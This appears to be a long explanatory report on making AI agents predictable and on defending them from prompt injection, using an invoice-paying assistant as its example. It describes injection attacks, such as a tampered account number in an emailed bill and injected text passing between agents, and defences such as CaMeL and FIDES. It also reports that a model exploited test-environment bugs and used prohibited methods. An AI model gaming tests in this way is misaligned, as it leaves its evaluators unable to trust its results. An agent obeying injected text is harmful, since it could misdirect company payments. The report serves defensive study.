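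*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference outright, arguing that variation among outputs is essential to language models. The narrower objection that greedy decoding hides close decisions from the company is easier to defend. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 55% and "ask" 45%, the assistant pays every time. Stored seeds largely answer this objection, because the company can run a doubtful invoice with 100 different seeds, count how often the assistant pays, and still replay any run.

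### How errors add up

Since nobody can work out each action beforehand, predicting an agent mostly means estimating how often it fails and on what. In the simplest estimate, each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
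| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

On these assumptions, an assistant that gets each step right 99 times out of 100 would still fail most 100-step tasks. This is consistent with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reports that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step. METR is a California nonprofit that tests AI models.

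However, errors are rarely independent. Suppose the assistant misreads one supplier's unusual invoice format at every step and handles all other formats perfectly. If that supplier sends 1% of the invoices, the success rate is 99% both per step and for whole tasks, however long the tasks are. At the other extreme, if every 100-step task contained exactly one error, the average success rate per step would again be 99%, but no task would succeed. A per-step average is therefore a poor guide to success on long tasks without knowing how the errors are distributed across tasks.

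The assumption that a single error ruins the task is also doubtful. If the assistant notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Checks in ordinary code between the steps could have a similar effect. But this helps only with errors the assistant can still undo.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates reliability on whole tasks, which avoids counting steps. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success at each task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success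 half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Neither figure measures how long an agent can run unattended.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. It added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, from the less dependable Blockchain.News, puts the model's 80% horizon at just "over three hours".

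If agents ran the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. Both models fall short of that:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at constant risk | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | over 3 h |

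This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent fails at some short ones too. METR found that, of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Deterministic inference could make only the mixed third more repeatable, because results on the others are already consistent. A manager who can't tell which group a task is in would still not know what to expect.

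METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would matter more to a company that makes payments. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The true figure could well be lower, because the 80% horizons are shorter than constant risk implies.

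The existing figures are already uncertain. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a slight change in ability can shift it a lot.

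OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the tasks prohibited. METR (2026) detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them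 useful.

Results from real work are also lower than the horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. That is a fair criticism of people who read the chart as a forecast for office work. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and that its horizons compare agents with new hires who don't know the project.

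OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful for prediction than any single horizon. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that serve its models. An accounts department would need a similar breakdown by type of bill to decide which types to send to staff.

The department would need about 300 correct results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the assistant gets fewer than 1% of typed bills wrong, because an assistant with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting 300 right in a row. The bills would all have to be different, since a deterministic assistant that handles one bill correctly will handle every copy of it correctly. The estimate would apply only to bills like the ones in the test.

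## What is gained when ordinary code decides the order of steps?

The company has less to estimate if it replaces the agent with a workflow that calls the model only for judgements that are hard to program, such as finding the amount on a photographed bill.

### The invoice assistant written both ways

A workflow for the invoices might look like this:

```
for each new email:
    bill = model("Give the supplier, invoice number and amount", email)
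    if a field is missing:                   send to staff, next email
    if the supplier is not in the records:   send to staff, next email
    if the invoice is already paid:          send to staff, next email
    if the amount differs from the order:    send to staff, next email
    if the amount is over 5,000 euros:
        if a person refuses approval:        next email
    pay the account in the records
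    write the payment to the log
```

The agent's program is shorter because it doesn't contain the procedure:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + email
repeat at most 10 times:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a final message:   stop
    result = run(the tool named in output)
    context = context + output + result
```

A tester can follow seven paths through the workflow. Four end at one of the first four checks, one ends when a person refuses a large payment, and two end in a payment, one with approval and one without. If the tester replaces the model's answers with prepared ones, seven test cases cover every path.

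The agent can call any of its six tools on each pass. The number of possible sequences of up to ten calls is

6⁰ + 6¹ + 6² + … + 6¹⁰ = 72,559,411

and each call can also contain different amounts, search terms or messages. Most of these sequences would probably never occur, but the code doesn't show which ones will. The tester has to run the agent many times and estimate.

Testing every path remains practical for larger workflows. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) reports that covering every path in ten business workflows, with 9 to 52 steps each, took about 102 test cases per program.

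However, tests that cover every path through the workflow don't check whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice and the model misreads the invoice number on the second copy. The misread number isn't among the paid invoices and the amount still matches the purchase order, so the workflow pays again. The company still has to estimate how often the model misreads invoice numbers, which it can do by checking the model's answers on a few hundred bills that staff have already read.

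The fixed order also limits what a stranger's email can do. Its text can influence the three fields the model returns, but none of them is an account number, and the model cannot send a reply or search the mailbox.

Permission rules placed in front of an agent's tools could block many of the same bad payments, but they are less useful for ensuring that the agent takes required actions. A rule can block a payment of €6,000, but it can't make an agent pay a bill on time or record what it paid. The workflow records the payment because the next line of code writes the log entry.

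### Operating procedures as source code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a general system for writing such workflows, built by engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba. An expert writes the operating procedure as a program, called a blueprint. An engine runs the blueprint, so the model never chooses the next step. The engine calls the model only at marked points, each with a narrow task and a required output format.

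One of Qiu and colleagues' blueprints diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. Code analyses a snapshot of the memory, scans the logs and looks up similar past cases. The model then explains the cause and suggests a remedy, and an engineer reviews the result. Taking a snapshot freezes the server for a moment, so the engine takes one only after the server has stopped handling customers' requests. The team reports that snapshots of busy servers caused about six incidents a quarter before it added this check and none afterwards.

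They also tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests with budgets and common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. All systems used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The blueprint produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several specialised agents work together, and 10.40% for ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The blueprint removes each restaurant from the list of choices once it is in the plan, so the plan can't include it twice.

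To check whether a system with the rules in its code does better only because it has more information, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and reran 100 of the tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5, ReAct 17 and the blueprint 37.2. This suggests that enforcing rules in code helps beyond the information the rules provide, because a model can break a rule even when it is in the prompt.

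The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published figures don't fit together:

- Qiu and colleagues count 11 breaches of common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, but their own results have about 46% of plans breaking at least one such rule.
- They define the score in the 100-task test as the average share of rules satisfied. Judging by their main results, that share should be above 60% for all three systems.
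- Their headline percentages correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, but not out of the 1,000 test tasks they describe.

The blueprint had 336 breaches of requirements stated in the request, such as the budget, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues had concentrated on the common-sense rules and had not written checks for all of the explicit ones, so the code could not enforce them all.

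### Capabilities as tested modules

Skillware, an open-source framework from ARPA Hellenic Logical Systems in Greece, usually leaves the order of steps to the model and fixes how each step works. Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, describes its modules, each of which contains:

- a contract listing the permitted inputs and their types;
- Python code that does the work;
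- instructions telling the model when to use the module;
- tests that run without a model;
- a description for catalogues.

The framework checks each call against the contract and rejects inputs of the wrong form before the Python code runs. Developers can also build a workflow by chaining modules in a fixed order, with conditions for skipping steps.

In the invoice assistant, a payment module would reject "about €1,800" as an amount, but it would accept €1,840 for a bill of €1,340 because both are valid numbers. Peilivanidis's claim that Skillware eliminates parameter errors is therefore true only of formatting errors.

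The module runs an irreversible action only if the call contains the value "confirmed: true". The check is in code, but the model supplies the value. This protects against a model skipping the confirmation step, but much less against one setting the value by mistake when no person has agreed. A record of approvals that the model can't write to would be safer.

Peilivanidis tested 23 models on the project's own benchmark, with 16 tasks for each. He reports overall success rates of 91.6% with Skillware and 81.5% without it, but gives the rate without it as 58.2% elsewhere in the paper. The models without Skillware had to write their own scripts, so much of the gain might come from having any ready-made tool. With plain tools and none of Skillware's checks, the success rate was 71.4%. Plain tools therefore account for about two-fifths of the improvement if the rate without Skillware was 58.2%,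 but they made the results worse if it was 81.5%, which is hard to believe.

Weaker models gained the most. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 6 to 15 successes out of 16, while Claude Sonnet 5 had 14 either way.

### A verifier for each level of the task

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, let a model propose the plan and the steps but have ordinary code decide whether to accept them. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. For a paper supplier's bill, the pairs might be:

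| Level | What it specifies | What its verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Pay this bill once, in full | The bank shows one payment for the right amount |
| Decomposition | Find the supplier, match the order, pay | The order and the account belong to the same supplier |
| Single step | Look up the supplier's account | The result is one account number from the records |

Each verifier first runs deterministic checks, called *gates*. If the result passes, the verifier can also query a model, called a *judge*. A controller written in ordinary code enforces the verdict by accepting the result, repeating the step, returning to the level where the fault arose, or giving up. Each level allows a limited number of rejections, so every run ends in either an accepted answer or a refusal that identifies the failed level.

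The full design also restricts memory. The controller stores accepted results in one place and rejections in another, and gives the model only what it needs for the current subtask. Afoud and Wu haven't yet built this part or the verifier for decomposition.

### VReAct's pilot

The pilot used five questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that can be answered only by linking several facts. Each question required finding four facts in twenty paragraphs, most of which were irrelevant. One was to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot.

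Every part of the system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at temperature zero. A run normally had a limit of twelve steps. Afoud and Wu compared five configurations in 47 runs:

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent loop | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loop with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loop with gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
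| Gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two configurations without gates never finished on their own. They ran until they reached the step limit or, when Afoud and Wu removed that limit, until the model provider refused further requests.

The gates rejected 24 results, and in eight of those cases the system then produced a different answer that passed. The judges rejected three results, which led to one such correction. The gates therefore accounted for eight of the nine corrections, without any extra calls to a model. A "correction" here means an answer that the verifiers accepted, and it may still be wrong.

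Planning made the results worse. Among the configurations with gates, 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not. In one planned run, the system correctly placed Esparza's birth in Guadalajara, then named the wrong navigator, and from there arrived at James Cook. The gates for single steps accepted each result because it had the right form and appeared in one of the paragraphs. A verifier for the decomposition, which was missing, could have detected that one step produced a person where the next needed a region.

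Afoud and Wu think their design predicts this failure, because they added planning without the verifier that belongs to it. A simpler explanation is that four subtasks had to share twelve steps, which left three for each, just enough to search, read and answer once. More steps might have helped as much as another verifier, and the pilot can't distinguish between the two explanations. The judge of plans didn't make up for the missing verifier. It rejected all five plans because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do, and the system then went ahead without them.

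A pilot of this size shows very little about how well the design works in general. Repeated runs at temperature zero were identical, so eight correct runs out of ten amount to four correct questions out of five. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 28% to 99%. The 15 runs without a plan are the same five questions, each run three times. Gates with a planner succeeded in one run out of ten, which seems inconsistent with Afoud and Wu's statement that both passes were identical, because identical passes should give an even number of successes.

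In addition to verification, the configurations with gates blocked repeated actions, stopped after unreadable output and shortened long search results. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that blocking repeats might by itself have prevented the endless loops, and they plan to test it separately.

The share of corrections credited to gates may not hold for stronger models either. In informal trials with larger models, the plain loop did finish, but sometimes with a fluent wrong answer that a judge rejected and no gate caught. Gates are good at catching malformed output, which weak models often produce.

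### Workflows and agents on the same tasks

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared workflows with agents on 19 tasks, including questions about tax, finance and medical records. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, compared with 0.56 and $1.66 for the agents.

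The agents led on seven tasks, though never by more than 0.09. The workflows' largest leads were much bigger, such as 0.75 against 0.32 on questions about financial data. The workflows' advantage probably comes partly from extra effort, because the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the agents used a default prompt.

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed script and an agent to download breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website, a task closer to paying invoices. They ran both twice, a week apart, for the same 69 patients. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

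| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 | 5 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 | 0 |

The script wrongly downloaded five documents. The team found in the logs that it had sometimes read the wrong part of the page or read it too early, and they corrected the code. They can't yet explain why the agent missed five reports in one round and found them in the next. But the study didn't test the main argument for using an agent, which is that it copes better with change, because the website's layout stayed the same throughout.

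In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), agents reproduced the results of published studies more often than a fixed series of prompts did with the same model, Qwen3-Coder, especially when several errors occurred together. This is probably because repairing one error in a program often reveals the next, so nobody can list the errors beforehand.

Precise instructions can provide some of a workflow's benefit without fixing the order of steps in code. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave agents the same twelve tasks with either vague instructions or precise ones that named the files and formats to use. Agents with precise instructions passed more of the checkpoints at about the same cost.

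The gap may also depend on the model. In the travel tests by Qiu and colleagues, the blueprint was 17.6 percentage points ahead of the best alternative with Claude Sonnet 4 but 5 points ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models in these comparisons are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the gap could be smaller now.

### The tangle of exceptions

Fixed workflows tend to accumulate special cases. The invoice workflow has no branch for credit notes, part deliveries, early-payment discounts or bills in dollars. If ten such features can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for seven test cases to cover. Somebody also has to decide how to handle combinations such as a discounted part delivery billed in dollars. Scripts that work through websites can also break whenever a page changes.

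Unforeseen cases are worse when they look ordinary. Suppose a supplier emails a bill, then withdraws it in a second email because it forgot a discount. The workflow handles one email at a time, so it pays the bill in full before it reaches the second email. An agent that searched the mailbox before paying might have noticed the withdrawal.

Defenders of workflows reply that many business tasks are predictable. Companies have often already written down the procedure for their clerks. Kumar and colleagues cite research that found that systems in actual use usually follow a hand-coded workflow. Writing a workflow needn't take long, either. The blueprints that Qiu and colleagues describe run from 87 to 332 lines of code. Developers wrote 53 workflows with help from an AI assistant, and more than 90% of them passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion.

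The remaining few needed a kind of branching that the engine lacked, or had business rules that contradicted each other. An agent would have met the same contradictions, but it might have resolved them silently, and differently each time. But these figures cover only the first version of each workflow. The objection is mainly about what happens after years of added exceptions, and Qiu and colleagues have no data on that.

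A workflow also doesn't have to handle every case, as long as it detects the ones it can't. Alibaba's workflow for crashes in an Android app stops when it can't match a crash to a source file, and passes the crash to an engineer. Qiu and colleagues report that this check and a similar one cut false reports from about 30% to 8%. When they removed the second check as an experiment, the workflow named a file that didn't exist as the cause.

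Some tasks have no procedure to write down. Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The blueprint solved 17 of 30 tasks and a ReAct agent solved 13, but both failed at growing plants and working out genetics, where the next step depends on the experiment's results. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended work of this kind.

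An accounts department could use both a conventional workflow and an agent. If the workflow can pay 95% of bills, on a day with forty invoices it sends two to the staff. An agent could investigate those two by searching the mailbox and reading the records, and then draft a recommendation. If the agent had no access to the payment tool, its mistakes would waste some of the staff's time but couldn't lead to a wrong payment unless somebody accepted a bad recommendation.

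## Can fixed rules outside the model limit what an agent does?

Without a payment tool, an agent can't make wrong payments, but it also can't pay bills. If the company wants the assistant to pay bills by itself, it can accept that the model is unpredictable and put ordinary code between the model and the bank. The model can then only request payments, and the code decides which ones go through. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's part the "probabilistic execution plane" and the code's part the "deterministic control plane". The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but other researchers have built and tested systems of this kind.

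### The reference monitor

The code between the model and the bank is meant to be a reference monitor. James Anderson described the idea in 1972 in a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. He set three requirements:

- The monitor checks every access, and no program can get around it.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

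A payment check for the invoice assistant could fail any of these requirements. If the assistant can also reach the bank through a web browser, the check doesn't cover every payment. If the assistant can write to the folder that holds the list of approvals, it can tamper with the list. The third requirement rules out using another language model as the monitor because, although a second model might catch many bad payments, nobody can analyse it completely.

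### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the Cornell University computer scientist Fred Schneider, works out a limit on monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. These monitors can base their decisions on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it would have done with other data.

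Schneider showed that execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", known as *safety* properties. Every run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, a run breaks a rule against paying unknown accounts as soon as it makes one such payment.

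Rules that require something good to happen eventually are *liveness* properties. An assistant that hasn't paid a bill yet might still pay it, so the monitor can't detect a violation at any step. Stopping the assistant would only ensure that the bill stays unpaid.

The monitor also can't enforce strict secrecy, because that requires comparing several possible runs. Suppose the assistant tells a supplier "we can't pay before Friday". The reply reveals something confidential if the assistant would have written a different one had the company's private mail been different. The monitor has access only to the reply the assistant actually wrote.

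The invoice assistant's requirements fall on both sides of the limit:

| Requirement | Enforceable? | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay an account outside the records | Yes | Compare the account with the records |
| Never pay an invoice twice | Yes | Keep a list of paid invoices |
| Never pay over €5,000 without approval | Yes | Add up all payments for the invoice and look for an approval |
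| Never alter the payment record | Yes | Refuse everything except new entries |
| Never pass confidential mail to outsiders | Only through a stricter rule | Refuse all messages to outsiders once the assistant has read confidential mail |
| Record each payment | After rewording | Refuse to pay until the record has an entry |
| Ask staff about mismatched invoices | In part | Refuse to pay them without a staff decision |
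| Pay every valid invoice in full and on time | No | Refuse part payments, but not make the assistant pay |

Some duties become enforceable when someone rewrites them as prohibitions, and the company can assign others to ordinary code. A missed deadline, for example, happens at a definite moment, but refusing actions won't prevent it. A timer that alerts the accountant two days before a bill is due might prevent it.

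### How CaMeL works

A simple monitor at the payment tool sees an account number and an amount, but not where they came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a Google DeepMind system called CaMeL. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

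1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see emails, web pages or other outside text.
2. A *quarantined* model reads outside text when the program calls it, and returns values such as a name or an amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches two records to each value, one of the value's sources and one of the people allowed to read it.
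4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their records, and then allows or denies the call.

One such policy, a three-line function, allows a program to change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

CaMeL's program resembles the workflow in the previous section, but a model writes a new program for each request. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the sequence of tool calls always follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which existing branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

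### An invoice with an altered account number

Suppose the accountant types "Pay this morning's bill from the paper supplier". The bill is genuine and comes to €1,840, but a criminal has changed the account number in the attachment. The privileged model might write this program:

```
mail = find_email(sender = "paper supplier", date = today)
bill = quarantined_model("Give the number, amount and account", mail)
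pay(bill.account, bill.amount, bill.number)
```

The company's policy for payments requires the account number to come from its own records.

| Step | Result | Source on record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | "paper supplier" | The accountant |
| Find the email | The message and its attachment | An outside sender |
| Extract the details | €1,840 and the altered account number | The email, through the quarantined model |
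| Check the policy | Refusal, because the account number came from an email | |

The interpreter rejects the altered number because of its source, even though the number may look normal, so nothing in this process has to detect the fraud. A better program would use the fix for the confused deputy problem and take the account from the company's records.

The amount is harder to deal with because it also comes from the email, and a policy that required a trusted source for every argument would refuse almost every bill. The company could take the amount from the purchase order instead, or accept the amount in the email only if it matches the order. CaMeL keeps the records that such a policy needs, but someone at the company has to choose the rule.

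If the company wrote no policies, the criminal would receive the money even though the assistant followed its plan exactly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies switched off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category of tests using the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and attaches labels to all the data.

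An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result receives the more restrictive label of each kind:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination. In the second line, only people who may read both documents may read a summary of them.

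Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless for handling mail. Once the model had read an email, everything it produced would be untrusted, and a policy could block all further payments. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and gives the model only their names. The model can pass a name to a tool or to a quarantined model. It can also open a variable and read the contents, but its context is untrusted from then on.

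As a compromise between hiding an email and opening it, the company could have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to the question "Does this email withdraw an earlier bill?" That answer is unlikely to carry an instruction, so the company might allow the assistant to act on it. In CaMeL, the privileged model would have to write this question before seeing any mail.

FIDES might stop the altered account number, depending on which policy it enforces. Costa and colleagues describe one policy that would block the payment because it requires the decision to pay and all the payment's arguments to be trusted. But in their experiments, their policy for sending money was looser and ignored the arguments' labels. That policy would allow the payment if the assistant passed along the hidden account number without opening it.

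### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building narrower agents that follow one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to do this, here applied to invoices:

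| Pattern | How the assistant would use it | What a stranger's email can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the accountant's request into a command from a fixed list and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before opening any mail | The contents of those calls, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that file |
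| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads mail without tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | A model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system turns a supplier's question into a database query, then deletes the question before writing a reply | Which query runs |

In one example of map-reduce, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. A model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into classifying it as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending a real invoice.

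The patterns that allow more tasks generally give outsiders more influence over the agent. With an action selector, the assistant couldn't use the amount from a photographed bill. With plan-then-execute it could, but whoever sent the photograph would influence the payment.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security tests set in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The table gives their counts of successful attacks and the average task completion rate across the four settings without attacks.

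| Design | Policies enforced? | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | No | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Plain agent with labels | Yes | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Agent that can't open variables | No | 0 | 47% | 18% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Policies stopped all the attacks on every design, but agents completed considerably fewer tasks with them. FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks, and more of them with the stronger model. In banking, the category most relevant to the invoice assistant, the plain agent with o1 completed 96% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed 56%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies prevent.

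Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeed against a plain agent, but only 152 of 629 did, about a quarter. They also inspected the successes that the benchmark had counted automatically and removed some of them, either because the policy had blocked the action or because the attack had only changed the text of an answer, for example by inserting a hotel recommendation. Their policies don't cover attacks of the second kind.

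The zeros also depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every field the attacks would come from. A company wouldn't know this in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the policies' drawbacks than of how many attacks they would stop in practice.

CaMeL similarly makes agents less useful. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on the 97 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 cases the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted, both with CaMeL alone and with their extension of it. They expect stronger planning models to reduce these failures. But both versions also blocked 17 legitimate tasks, and a better model wouldn't necessarily help with those. *The LLMbda Calculus* likewise reports a "utility collapse" when CaMeL's policies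 are on. It also reports that a newer system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, but this has to be confirmed by independent tests. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter or add to the prompt.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that give each other tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL without policies. The 0.2% rate is far lower than the 138 successes in 141 trials, probably because the two tests used different kinds of attack.

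However, they showed that CaMeL's guarantee for individual agents doesn't extend to the group. In a demonstration with three agents, text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached another as part of its instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0%, but it also made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models. If the invoice assistant passed its bills to a second agent for payment, it would also have to pass along the record of each value's source.

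### Checking the program before it runs

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far. CaMeL has the whole program before the first tool call, so ordinary code can examine every path through it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to check some liveness rules as well.

CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of states and transitions. Someone writes the rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or before something else. One rule for a computer security team concerns incident tickets:

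AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule therefore requires the program to eventually resolve each ticket it opens or escalate it to a specialist team. A similar rule for the invoice assistant might require the program to eventually pay each bill it finds or ask the staff about it.

Standard software called a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo.

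To test this, the researchers wrote seven rules and, for each rule, a faulty program that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result doesn't show how often such faults occur. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks made while a program runs. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools. Most of the other six depend on facts that aren't known before the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

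This method works only because there is a program to examine. In an ordinary agent loop, the next step doesn't exist until the model produces it. Even when a program passes, the check guarantees only that it will request the payment, which the bank might still reject.

### A permitted payment can be the wrong one

These systems guarantee only that every tool call either satisfies the policy or doesn't happen, whatever a stranger writes in an email. This holds even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, provided that the interpreter and tools work correctly, the labels are accurate, and the policy expresses what the company wants.

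The guarantee doesn't cover whether a permitted action is correct. Four kinds of error could still lead the invoice assistant to make a bad payment:

- The quarantined model reads €1,340 as €1,840, and the policy accepts amounts from emails.
- The bill is for paper that never arrived, and the money goes to a real supplier.
- An employee has entered the wrong account number in the company's records, which the policy trusts.
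- The privileged model misunderstands the request and pays last month's bill.

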